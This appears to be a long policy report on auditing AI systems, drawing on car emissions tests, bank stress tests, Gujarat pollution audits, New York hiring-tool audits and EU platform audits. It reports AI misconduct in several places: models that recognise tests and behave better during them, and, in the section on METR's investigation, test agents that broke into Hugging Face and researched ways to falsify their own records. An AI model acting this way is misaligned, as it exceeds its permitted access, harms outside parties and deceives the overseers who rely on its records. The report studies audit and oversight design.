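Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access. They note that the results of black-box tests depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and deployed the system. They mention deployment details only briefly and don't discuss the proportions of different uses, but their reasoning applies to those proportions too, because an auditor who doesn't know how people use a system can't make a practical assessment of its effects on society.

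A developer can share usage information without handing over its logs.

| Form of access | What the auditor learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals | How common each task, tool and user group is | The developer chooses the categories, and outsiders can't recount |
| Queries that the company runs | Answers to the auditor's own questions about the full logs | The company could run them on incomplete data |
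| Conversations that users donate | What people write and how the replies go wrong | People may keep the most sensitive conversations back |
| Records from customers | One institution's real tasks, tools and outcomes | Other institutions may differ |

Published totals would settle many disputes about proportions, and they pose the least risk to privacy if the groups are large. They can't show what a typical request looks like. Donated conversations can, but they come in the wrong proportions. Suppose an assistant fails in 1% of everyday chats and 10% of chats about health or money. The sensitive chats make up 20% of real use, but only 5% of the donated ones. The donated sample gives a failure rate of

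0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%,

while the true rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

If the developer publishes the 20% figure, the auditor can correct the estimate without seeing any private conversations. The correction assumes that the sensitive chats people donate resemble the ones they withhold. That is doubtful for the most painful subjects, so the auditor should treat the 2.8% as approximate.

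Auditors have more freedom if they can write their own queries for the company to run on its logs. Casper and colleagues describe auditors developing tests on mock versions of the model and its data, then submitting them to run on the real ones. An auditor could do the same with logs. For instance, it could write a program that counts questions about patients on many medicines, and the company would return only the total. To check that the company used complete data, the auditor could include a query whose answer it already knows, such as how many requests the hospital network sent last month.

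Some questions can be answered only if a person reads the conversations. Auditors could do this on the company's premises, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for other sensitive material. Casper and colleagues make a similar proposal and cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. They also want a procedure for settling disputes when a developer says that a request would expose too much. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest thing to on-site inspection in AI so far. How much they can help build a realistic distribution depends on whether they have access to users' conversations or only to the models and the staff.

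Outsiders can get usage records from customers without going through the developer. The UK institute was a customer when it logged its own staff's use of Claude Code, and a retailer could log its refund chats in the same way. The retailer also has the order system, so it could let a new model work with a copy of that system instead of replaying the chats without tools.

Customers could also use such records to choose between products. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) describes software that replays a recorded coding session with a different agent while a simulated user pursues the original user's aims. In one study, participants replayed their own sessions to compare agents. The simulated user makes only the requests the real user made in the recording, even if the new agent's work would have prompted others. It also reads every tool result, so it may catch mistakes that a busy person might miss by skimming.

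One institution's records can't support a claim about all users. An auditor could combine records from many institutions, but those that keep good logs and agree to share them may also be the ones that use AI most carefully. The developer's totals for each kind of customer would show which kinds were missing from the combined records.

### A test that would settle the question

A larger test could follow the design of OpenAI's WildChat study. It would cover new models from several developers, including chatbots and agents. Before each release, outsiders would forecast how often the model would fail, using only public data and customers' records, and the developer would make its own forecast from its logs. Everyone would use the same graders. After release, an independent auditor with access to each company's traffic would measure the actual failure rates.

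The most useful comparison would be how often each forecast correctly predicted whether a model met its limit. An average error of 2.44 might be harmless if most systems were far from their limits, and an error of 1.75 could be too large if most were close. If outsiders were right about as often as developers, they could challenge a specification without seeing the logs. If they did well on chat and badly on agents, which seems most likely given the WildChat errors, regulators could demand usage data for agents but not for chat.

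WildChat was already two to three years old when OpenAI checked it, and people will keep finding new uses for AI that older datasets don't contain. Even if outsiders could do most audits without the logs, an independent auditor would still need to repeat the check against them occasionally to find out whether the public data was out of date.

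## Whether a published specification can be kept from being gamed

People have to see a specification before they can contest it. A hospital, for example, can't object to the mix of patients in a test without knowing what that mix is. But the developer can read the specification too, and train its model on the cases described there. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. They warn that even publishing the audit method helps a dishonest developer, who could train a model to hide the signs an auditor looks for without changing how the model behaves in use.

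Car regulators and bank supervisors have faced the same problem for years. European carmakers knew the whole emissions test in advance. American banks knew the scenario they would be tested on, but not the full models used to estimate their losses under it.

### Tuning cars to a published test

Until 2017, carmakers in the EU measured the CO2 emissions of new models in a laboratory on the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed pattern of speeds that they all knew. The EU limited each carmaker's average emissions as measured in that test, so a carmaker gained from a lower laboratory figure regardless of its cars' emissions on the road.

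The European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024) found that the real emissions of new cars did not fall between 2009 and 2019, mainly because manufacturers focused on reducing emissions in laboratory tests rather than on the road. In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026), Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff of the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, tracked the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed the official figure.

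| Cars registered in | Laboratory test | Source of the road figures | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Drivers' fuel records | 4% |
| 2016 | Old | Drivers' fuel records | about 37% |
| 2018 | Old | Drivers' fuel records | 30% |
| 2018 | New | Drivers' fuel records | about 8% |
| 2021 | New | Fuel monitors in cars | 18% |
| 2023 | New | Fuel monitors in cars | 19% |

These figures exclude plug-in hybrids. Much of the growth under the old test was lawful. According to the auditors' statement, carmakers "exploited loopholes in test requirements" (Van Overstraeten, 2024, *EU Auditors Say Real CO2 Emissions From Most Cars Have Not Fallen*).

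The new test, the WLTP, replaced the old one in stages from 2017. For cars registered in 2018, it cut the gap from 30% to about 8%. The gap shrank because the more demanding test raised the official figures, not because the cars had become cleaner. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) assumes that a car with a combustion engine emits 21% more on the new test than on the old. A car that emitted 40% more than its old figure would therefore emit 1.40 ÷ 1.21 = 1.16 times its new one, a gap of 16%.

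The apparent jump from 8% to 18% comes mostly from the change in data. The drivers' records come from a German website where people, most of them private car owners, log their fuel. The monitors also cover company cars, which had a gap about 8 points larger in earlier research. The gap in the drivers' records alone was about 12% in 2023. When the ICCT published an earlier estimate from such records, the carmakers' association ACEA objected that the data were "not fully representative", according to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. ACEA was right, but the monitors it preferred showed a larger gap.

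It is unclear whether carmakers are now tuning their cars to the new test. Peter Mock of the ICCT warned in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) that the new test had loopholes of its own. The drivers' records show the gap rising slowly since 2018, but Dutch fuel-card data analysed by TNO (2025), a research institute, show it falling until 2022 and then rising. Heavier traffic or faster driving could also widen the gap.

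### Fraud needed other remedies

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted 11 million cars with software that cheated diesel tests. The software, known as a defeat device, recognised the laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. It hid nitrogen oxide emissions, not CO2, so the gaps in the table don't measure the fraud. A more realistic laboratory test would not have stopped it, since Volkswagen could have programmed the software to recognise that test too.

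Regulators dealt with hidden pollution by measuring cars outside the laboratory. By late 2017 the EU had a limit on air pollutants in road tests, though not on CO2. After the scandal it also gave the Commission more power over the approval of new models and required more checks on cars that had just left the factory or were already in use. But when the European Court of Auditors visited three countries, it found that the authorities in two of them had not carried out the required checks on manufacturers.

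New petrol, diesel and hybrid cars have had to carry fuel monitors since 2021. Carmakers can still lawfully tune a car to the test, but the monitors record fuel use and distance, so everyone can see how far the official figure is from actual consumption. They would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because they don't measure nitrogen oxides.

The new laboratory test is as public as the old one, but somebody now also measures what the cars do outside the laboratory. An AI specification could probably be public too, if somebody checked the developer's test results against a sample of real use after release. Vishwarupe and colleagues also say that audits need such monitoring, because a model can be tuned to the audited distribution and remain unstable elsewhere.

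The EU may go further and penalise carmakers whose gap grows. By the end of 2026 the Commission must assess a mechanism that would use the monitor data to adjust each manufacturer's emissions performance from 2030. Díaz and colleagues propose doing this by lowering the future emissions targets of a carmaker whose gap has grown, and think it could start in 2027. A carmaker would then gain little by tuning a car to the test, much as deVadoss's penalty removes the gain from declaring a false mix.

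### Plug-in hybrids and a wrong mix

The largest gap in the car data comes from an assumption about how people drive. A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge and an engine for when the battery runs down. Its official CO2 figure depends on a "utility factor", the share of its distance that the rules assume it will drive on battery power. The utility factor is a declared mix of two kinds of use, like the mix of chats and agent tasks.

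Díaz and colleagues put the gap for these cars at 265% for those registered in 2021 and 401% for those registered in 2023. The newest data cover cars registered in 2024. According to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, the 220,000 cars in those data emitted 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road and 24 in official tests, a gap of about 500%. (T&E is a campaign group and calculates the gap slightly differently, so its figure for 2023 was 386%.)

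Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits nothing on battery power and 170 grams per kilometre on its engine. An official figure of 24 grams would mean that it runs on the battery for 86% of the distance, and a real figure of 145 would mean 15%. This calculation overstates the error, because the engine often helps even when the battery has charge. But the share of electric driving is still the main cause of the gap, as Díaz and colleagues identify. *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), a study by the Commission's own researchers, similarly finds that this share accounts for most of the variation in these cars' emissions.

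The rules themselves contained the wrong mix, so this gap could arise without any carmaker cheating, and hiding the rules would not have helped. The EU is instead correcting the utility factor, with one change in 2025 and another due in 2027.

T&E reports that ACEA wants the EU to cancel the 2027 correction, and a draft in the European Parliament would suspend later ones, according to newmobility.news (2026). Carmakers say that plug-in hybrids have improved since 2023, but in the new data their real emissions rose by 5% in a year. So a company can also game a public specification by lobbying to keep a mistake in it. A right to object is open to the developer as well as the hospital, which is a good reason to make every objector produce figures on real use.

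### Bank stress tests

Each year the US Federal Reserve writes a scenario for a severe recession and tests whether the large banks it supervises could keep lending through it. The 2026 test covers 32 banks and assumes that unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Federal Reserve then uses its models to estimate each bank's losses, which help determine how much capital the bank must hold.

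For years the Federal Reserve published the scenario but not the full models. It feared that banks would use them to improve their results without becoming safer, or would all copy them and share the same blind spots. Suppose the model predicts a 6% loss on every loan in some category, when half of them would lose 3% and the other half 9%. The riskier loans usually pay more interest, so a bank that knew the formula could fill the category with them. In a recession the bank would lose 9% on them, while the test still predicted 6%.

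Secrecy also has drawbacks. A bank has to meet a capital requirement set by a formula it can't check, and outsiders can't find the formula's mistakes, including that it treats safe and risky loans alike.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on its stress test models, how it designs scenarios, and the scenarios for 2026. *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* describes its proposal to publish the models' equations, variables and assumptions, and to consult the public on each year's scenarios and before any material change to the models. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argues that this will make the models fairer and more effective and the Federal Reserve more accountable. She also complained that the Federal Reserve had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

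On 4 February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios "substantially similar" to the ones it had proposed for comment. It also kept banks' existing capital requirements until 2027, when it can calculate new ones with models that take the comments into account. This gives critics time to find mistakes before the models affect those requirements. But the 2026 test can't show whether banks will exploit the published models, because its results don't change how much capital they must hold.

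A supervisor can limit this kind of gaming by applying the scenario to what a bank held on a date before publication. An AI auditor could do the same by fixing the model version before publishing the questions. This protects only one audit, because the next model can train on everything published so far.

An older American stress test was fully public, and it failed badly. It applied to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee home loans, and the government had to take control of both in September 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, identify two main faults, each of which made the test greatly underestimate the coming losses. The regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force, and the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

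Both faults could have arisen without gaming. The test would have failed even if both companies had been honest, because the housing market had changed and the model had not. A regulator that writes a model into public rules may be slow to update it, and the Federal Reserve's plan to consult on every material change carries the same risk. An AI specification would go out of date much faster than a mortgage model.

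### A coding test that models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. AI companies once routinely used it to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create it, said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI had found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

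OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If a program could pass those tests only by matching the expected solution, even a brilliant programmer who had never seen the problems might score no more than about 84%. A model that remembered the published fixes could score higher, so the highest scores would partly reflect memory.

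Because the problems and their fixes were on the internet, models could learn the answers, but anyone could also inspect the tests and show that they were wrong. If the problems had been secret, the scores would have been harder to inflate, but a company that failed a faulty test would have had trouble proving that the test was wrong.

### What an objector could still see

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose several defences for AI audits, including more than one deployment distribution, held-out tests, regular changes of method and "graduated disclosure". They give each only a few words and say that a gap will remain. The table applies these defences to the medicines assistant, along with the simpler one of hiding only the sample.

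| Defence | What the developer can't see beforehand | What a hospital could see and challenge | How the developer could still game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the rules, hide the sample | The individual questions | Kinds of patient, proportions, exclusions and scoring rules | Train for the listed kinds of question and neglect others |
| Several distributions | Nothing, unless the auditor also hides the samples | Every mix, and it could propose its own | Tune the model to all the mixes but not to uses that they all omit |
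| Held-out portion | Some questions, or a whole source of questions | The public portion and the rule for choosing the rest | Recover the hidden questions from its own logs |
| Rotation | The current questions | All retired questions | Train on retired questions that resemble the new ones |
| Graduated disclosure | Whatever the auditor has not yet released | More at each stage, depending on its access | Get the material from someone with earlier access |

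The hospital loses least if only the sample is hidden. Its dispute with the developer was about whether patients on many medicines account for 20% or 60% of questions, and it could still see and challenge that figure. It couldn't check whether the questions sound like real ones or whether the marking is correct, but its doctors could write some of the hidden questions. The sealed audit hides the sample most securely, because the uses it will cover haven't happened yet.

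Training the assistant on the published rules can also help real patients, but not if it improves only on the test's wording or format. Keeping some of the questions hidden can reveal this. Suppose the assistant fails 8 of 400 public questions and 24 of 400 hidden ones. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, so the 2% failure rate on the public questions is probably misleadingly low. With only 100 questions of each kind, 2 failures against 6 would be weak evidence of a real difference.

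The auditor has to decide which questions to hold out. If the published and held-out questions are random draws from the same pool, comparing a model's scores on the two sets will catch a model that has memorised the published questions, but not one that has adapted to the style of the whole pool. To catch that adaptation, the auditor could hold out all the questions from one hospital. That hospital could check its own questions, but no other outsider could challenge them until the audit was over.

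The developer can also record hidden questions when the auditor sends them to a model on the developer's computers. The Commission's power to make a developer switch off its logging would help prevent this. If the developer is allowed to submit many versions of the model, it can also learn about the questions from its scores, so the auditor should limit the number of attempts.

Rotation replaces some of the questions at regular intervals. If an auditor retired a quarter of them every three months, each question would stay secret for a year, and the hospital could then read it and complain about any mistake. But a change in the score may come from the new questions instead of the model. To tell which, the auditor could run the old and new questions on the same model version and report both results, as with the two figures for cars registered in 2018. Rotating the cases would not have fixed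 the test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac unless the regulator had also updated its assumptions.

Disclosing the specification in stages could combine these defences. The auditor might publish the rules before the audit, let an expert chosen by the hospitals read the sample under a confidentiality agreement, and publish everything once the model has been replaced. The expert must not pass anything to the developer, which is awkward when the hospital is also the developer's customer.

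Late disclosure also brings back the problem of objections made after everybody knows the result. Some of these should still count. If an answer key says that a dangerous combination of medicines is safe, the auditor should correct it at once, whoever benefits. An objection to the proportions could wait for the next audit, if the hospital had a chance to raise it before this one.

### Where cars and banks are poor guides

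Carmakers tune engines deliberately, and Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised the test. An AI model, however, can pick up a published test from the internet without anyone intending it, and can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. This makes it harder to distinguish lawful tuning from fraud. A regulator might have to ask what the developer knew and whether it tried to keep the test out of its training data, but the answers would not show users how the model behaves.

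Bank supervisors can choose a stress-test scenario without showing that it is likely, because it represents an extreme recession. A deployment distribution represents ordinary use, so records of that use can prove it wrong. Bank stress tests are therefore a better precedent for letting an authority write worst-case tests than for letting it decide alone what doctors usually ask.

A car also does little to change its users' habits. A plug-in hybrid's performance depends on whether its owner charges it, but a new engine seldom changes where people drive. A better medicines assistant may lead doctors to ask it about harder cases, which would open a gap between its test results and its performance in use even if no one had tuned it to the test. An auditor who saw the gap would have to run the old questions on the new model to find out whether the model or the questions had changed.

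The largest difference is speed. The gap under the old driving cycle took 15 years to grow from 4% to 37%, and the European Environment Agency (2026) did not publish data that include cars registered in 2024 until September 2026. A developer can change a model's prompt, tools or training every week, so a check that took two years would describe a system no longer in use. But while car data are collected when a car visits a garage, a developer that hosts its own model logs each use as it happens. An auditor with access to those logs could compare a test result with real use within days.

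## Whether independent auditors change what is found

An auditor with access to the logs might find that a system does worse in use than in its tests. Supporters of outside participation, including Vishwarupe and colleagues, assume that an independent auditor would report this. Critics expect that auditors will depend on the developer for fees, cooperation and future invitations, and so will soften their findings. No published experiment appears to have tested either view on AI systems, and the best evidence comes from factories in western India.

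### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the readings to the state regulator.

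The old system had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, though a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported.

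The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the plant had no control over the fee.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about 10 days after the auditor's visit.
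- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't know that this could happen.

| System | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to engineers | Gap |
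|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not low enough to look suspicious.

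Some audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new one. So the new system, which paid more, did not change results only by attracting better auditors. The firms evidently knew how to audit honestly and did so more often when they had a financial incentive.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few very high readings at plants under the old system account for part of this difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be penalized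 after an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

Honest auditing changed behaviour in Gujarat partly because the regulator already punished serious violations. An AI developer would have less reason to respond to an audit if failing it had no consequences.

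### Separating the parts of the reform

The researchers introduced the parts of the new system as a package, and they say they had too few plants to test each one separately. An AI regulator that wants to save money by copying only one part therefore can't learn from the experiment which one to choose.

They argue that higher fees, checks on the readings and random assignment of auditors depend on one another. If a plant pays more but nobody checks the readings, the auditor can keep the extra money and still invent them. If engineers check the readings but the plant still chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor get work. Random assignment alone doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

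The evidence about the separate effects of the accuracy bonus and the engineers' checks is weaker. When the bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend. The researchers didn't randomise the timing of the bonus, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have caused the rise. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after engineers had recently checked one of their clients.

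The gains might not last. The experiment ran for only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that engineers and auditors could eventually collude.

### Fixed limits and announced visits

Under both systems, the regulation listed the same pollutants and set the same limits, so neither the auditors nor the plants could choose what to measure. The experiment therefore tested whether auditors reported honestly against a specification that somebody else had written.

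The medicines assistant missed dangerous interactions in 3% of answers under the developer's mix of patients and 7% under the hospital network's. If a central fund hired an auditor at random and gave it the developer's mix, an honest audit would still report 3%. The reforms in Gujarat would stop the auditor from falsely reporting 1%, but they wouldn't reveal the 7% failure rate under the hospital network's mix.

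Plants under both systems also knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters that day and switch them off afterwards. The engineers came without warning. Some of the 29-point gap under the old system may come from plants that were cleaner on the day of the audit. Advance notice can't explain most of the gap, because the new system cut it to 5 points while auditors still made appointments.

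Organisations sometimes behave better while they are being inspected. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audits and inspections in many fields, cites a study of 205 hospitals in England in which patients found the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. A model that recognises a test could also behave better during it, and an auditor with no ties to the developer would be fooled as easily as any other.

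### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws that require independent audits of algorithms. Employers who use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each rate by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 10% of women and 20% of men, the ratio for women is 0.5. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

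Under the city's rules, an audit should normally use "historical data", meaning records of employers' real use of the tool. An employer may rely on an audit that pools several employers' records if that employer contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there aren't enough records for a statistically meaningful result, the auditor may use test data, and the published summary must explain why test data was used and where it came from.

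By default, the deployment distribution is a record of past use, so nobody has to invent a mix of applicants. But the employer or the tool's vendor holds the records, and the employer normally chooses and pays the auditor. Applicants have no formal say in which records the auditor receives.

Pooling employers' data can hide a problem even if everyone is honest. Suppose an employer contributes records of 500 men and 500 women, and the tool selected 20% of the men but only 10% of the women. Other employers contribute records of 4,500 men and 4,500 women, and the tool selected 20% of each. Across the pool, the tool selected 20% of the men and 19% of the women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.95. The employer may publish that figure although its own ratio is 0.5. The auditor may also exclude from the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and an overall result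 is most likely to conceal problems in groups that small.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that play a large part in the decision and leaves employers to judge whether theirs does. An employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered, so the published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

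In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's own agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025). The city has promised to adopt most of the review's recommendations.

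As in Gujarat, a second set of inspectors found much more than the first. But they found possible violations of the duties to audit and disclose, which don't show whether the tools were biased or whether a differently appointed auditor would have calculated different ratios.

### Audits of large platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Each company chooses its own auditor. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains that the rules set out how a platform must verify its auditor's abilities and independence.

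The platform also shapes what the auditor assesses. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) notes that a key part of the audit is analysing the platform's own assessment of the risks it creates, such as the spread of illegal content. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that some published reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. For instance, the Act requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner. A platform that defined this as ten days and took nine would pass, while one that defined it as two days and took three would fail despite being three times as fast.

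KPMG, an accounting firm with a commercial interest in such audits, counts adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of the 19 platforms in the first year. This suggests that auditors don't simply find whatever the client wants. An auditor may worry more about its own reputation, or about a regulator reading the report, than about losing one client. But the count doesn't show how serious the findings were, or what an auditor chosen by the Commission would have found.

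The auditors were weaker on questions that required judgement. DSA Observatory's review of most of the first reports found that auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks properly, especially those from recommender systems, which choose what users see. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) argues that without clear standards, the value of an audit depends on which firm does it and how the firm and platform define the key terms. An auditor may be willing to report that a client missed a benchmark, but not that the benchmark was too easy.

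A platform can also change auditors. After a critical audit, the social network X hired a new firm, BDO, instead of working on the previous auditor's recommendations, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). BDO may be just as strict, but a plant under Gujarat's new system couldn't have replaced its auditor.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

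In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation and is the most detailed public account of what an outside investigator could do at a leading AI company.

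| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Time on the premises | Six days for three investigators, over three visits |
| Scope | Seven questions, within dates that OpenAI set |
| Data | OpenAI supplied records; METR could ask for more but couldn't search OpenAI's systems |
| Publication | METR could describe the general scope and terms; OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

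The agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how much the agents had damaged security. METR also couldn't test the internal model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

METR first worked with about 285 agent transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That search could have missed agents that helped in less obvious ways. After METR described the gaps in its draft reports, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, which covered any agent using the main message board. METR then picked 100 messages from the board at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR says the extra visits led it to expand and revise the report significantly.

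The investigators' persistence changed what they found because OpenAI agreed to provide more data. The terms given in METR's report include no right to insist on it. An auditor could run the same kind of check on a developer's sample of real use by choosing known requests at random and seeing whether they appear in the sample.

METR's policy is to refuse payment, but it still had reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. It says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that a harsh report could discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. It acknowledges that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This admission supports critics of outside audits, but the published report still includes serious findings. It describes about 700 agents joining the attack and agents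 researching ways to falsify their own records.

OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the main model was trained. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. Without that statement, readers would have no way to judge what the redactions hid.

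METR also depended on OpenAI's technology, because the transcripts were so long that it used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but couldn't rule it out. An independent organisation is less independent than its contract suggests if it can read the evidence only with the developer's model.

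OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the outside assessment informed its analysis. It is not known how much OpenAI would have found or published without it. The terms also covered only one incident investigation, and the evaluators who have since been embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI work under other agreements.

### Rewards for vigilance

Even if someone other than the developer pays auditors, offering a bounty for every problem found can backfire. Bova, Di Stefano and Han use a game-theory model of "vigilant incentives" to argue that developers would learn to behave well when their auditor is careful, so careful auditors would find few problems and earn few bounties. Their model supports paying auditors by default and withholding the money when they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have caught.

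Suppose, for illustration, that a careful audit costs the auditor 2 more than a careless one. With a bounty of 10 per problem, a careful auditor whose clients all behave well finds nothing and loses 2. If the auditor instead receives 10 for every audit but forfeits the fee when someone later discovers a missed failure, careful work leaves 8. Careless work leaves 10 × (1 − q) on average, where q is the chance that the auditor misses a failure and someone later discovers it. Careful work pays better once q is above 20%.

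This is theory and rests on assumptions about how developers and auditors adapt to each other. Gujarat's accuracy bonus is the closest thing to a real test, but it worked somewhat differently because it rewarded readings that matched the engineers'.

Both schemes need someone to check the auditor, which for an AI system could mean judging a sample of real use after release. They also need an agreed specification of what the audit covers. If the specification covered only family doctors and the medicines assistant failed in hospitals, the auditor could fairly argue that it had missed nothing within its task, and it would keep its fee.

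### Evidence for each feature of independence

Auditors called "independent" can work in very different ways. Raji and colleagues compare ten third-party audit schemes in the United States, covering areas from organic food labels to nursing homes. In six of them, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. In the other four, a public regulator does the audit. All ten give auditors some access to information that the public doesn't have. Auditors of AI systems often lack such access, which Raji and colleagues see as the biggest weakness in AI auditing. Their survey also collects studies of individual features of audit schemes.

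| Feature | Evidence that it matters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company doesn't choose or pay the auditor | The Gujarat experiment; car owners who can choose an inspector pick lenient ones | Gujarat combined it with repeat checks |
| Somebody repeats the auditor's measurements | Part of the Gujarat experiment | No separate randomised test |
| The auditor sells the company no other services | Emissions testers with more to sell passed more cars that should have failed | One study found no effect on expert reports for takeover targets, though it found that ordinary audits could suffer |
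| Auditors don't stay with one company for long | In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, monitors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before | New auditors know less, and results of compulsory rotation are mixed |
| Managers don't filter what the auditor sees | Factory audits in which managers screened information and interviews missed major violations | A study of one audit firm |
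| Auditors have training and review each other's work | A randomised trial with food inspectors made them more accurate and consistent | Improves skill more than independence |

The case is strongest for taking the appointment and payment of auditors away from the audited company, because a randomised experiment and several observational studies support it. Raji and colleagues warn that their selection of features is incomplete and that the features may depend on one another. For example, access may help only if the auditor is also free to report what it finds.

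None of this evidence compares audits in which different parties wrote the specification. In Gujarat, the regulation fixed the specification for everyone. New York's rules prescribe part of it, and the platforms in Europe influence it, but neither case has a comparison group.

The closest evidence comes from two voluntary audits of hiring software. Pymetrics, which sells such software, helped to frame the questions in its own audit. Its competitor HireVue controlled the scope of its audit, which examined documents about only one assessment and didn't independently test the company's data or models. Raji and colleagues reasonably treat both audits as compromised. The audits show that a company can narrow the questions an auditor asks, but nobody repeated either one with a scope chosen by an outsider, so we don't know how much the findings would have changed.

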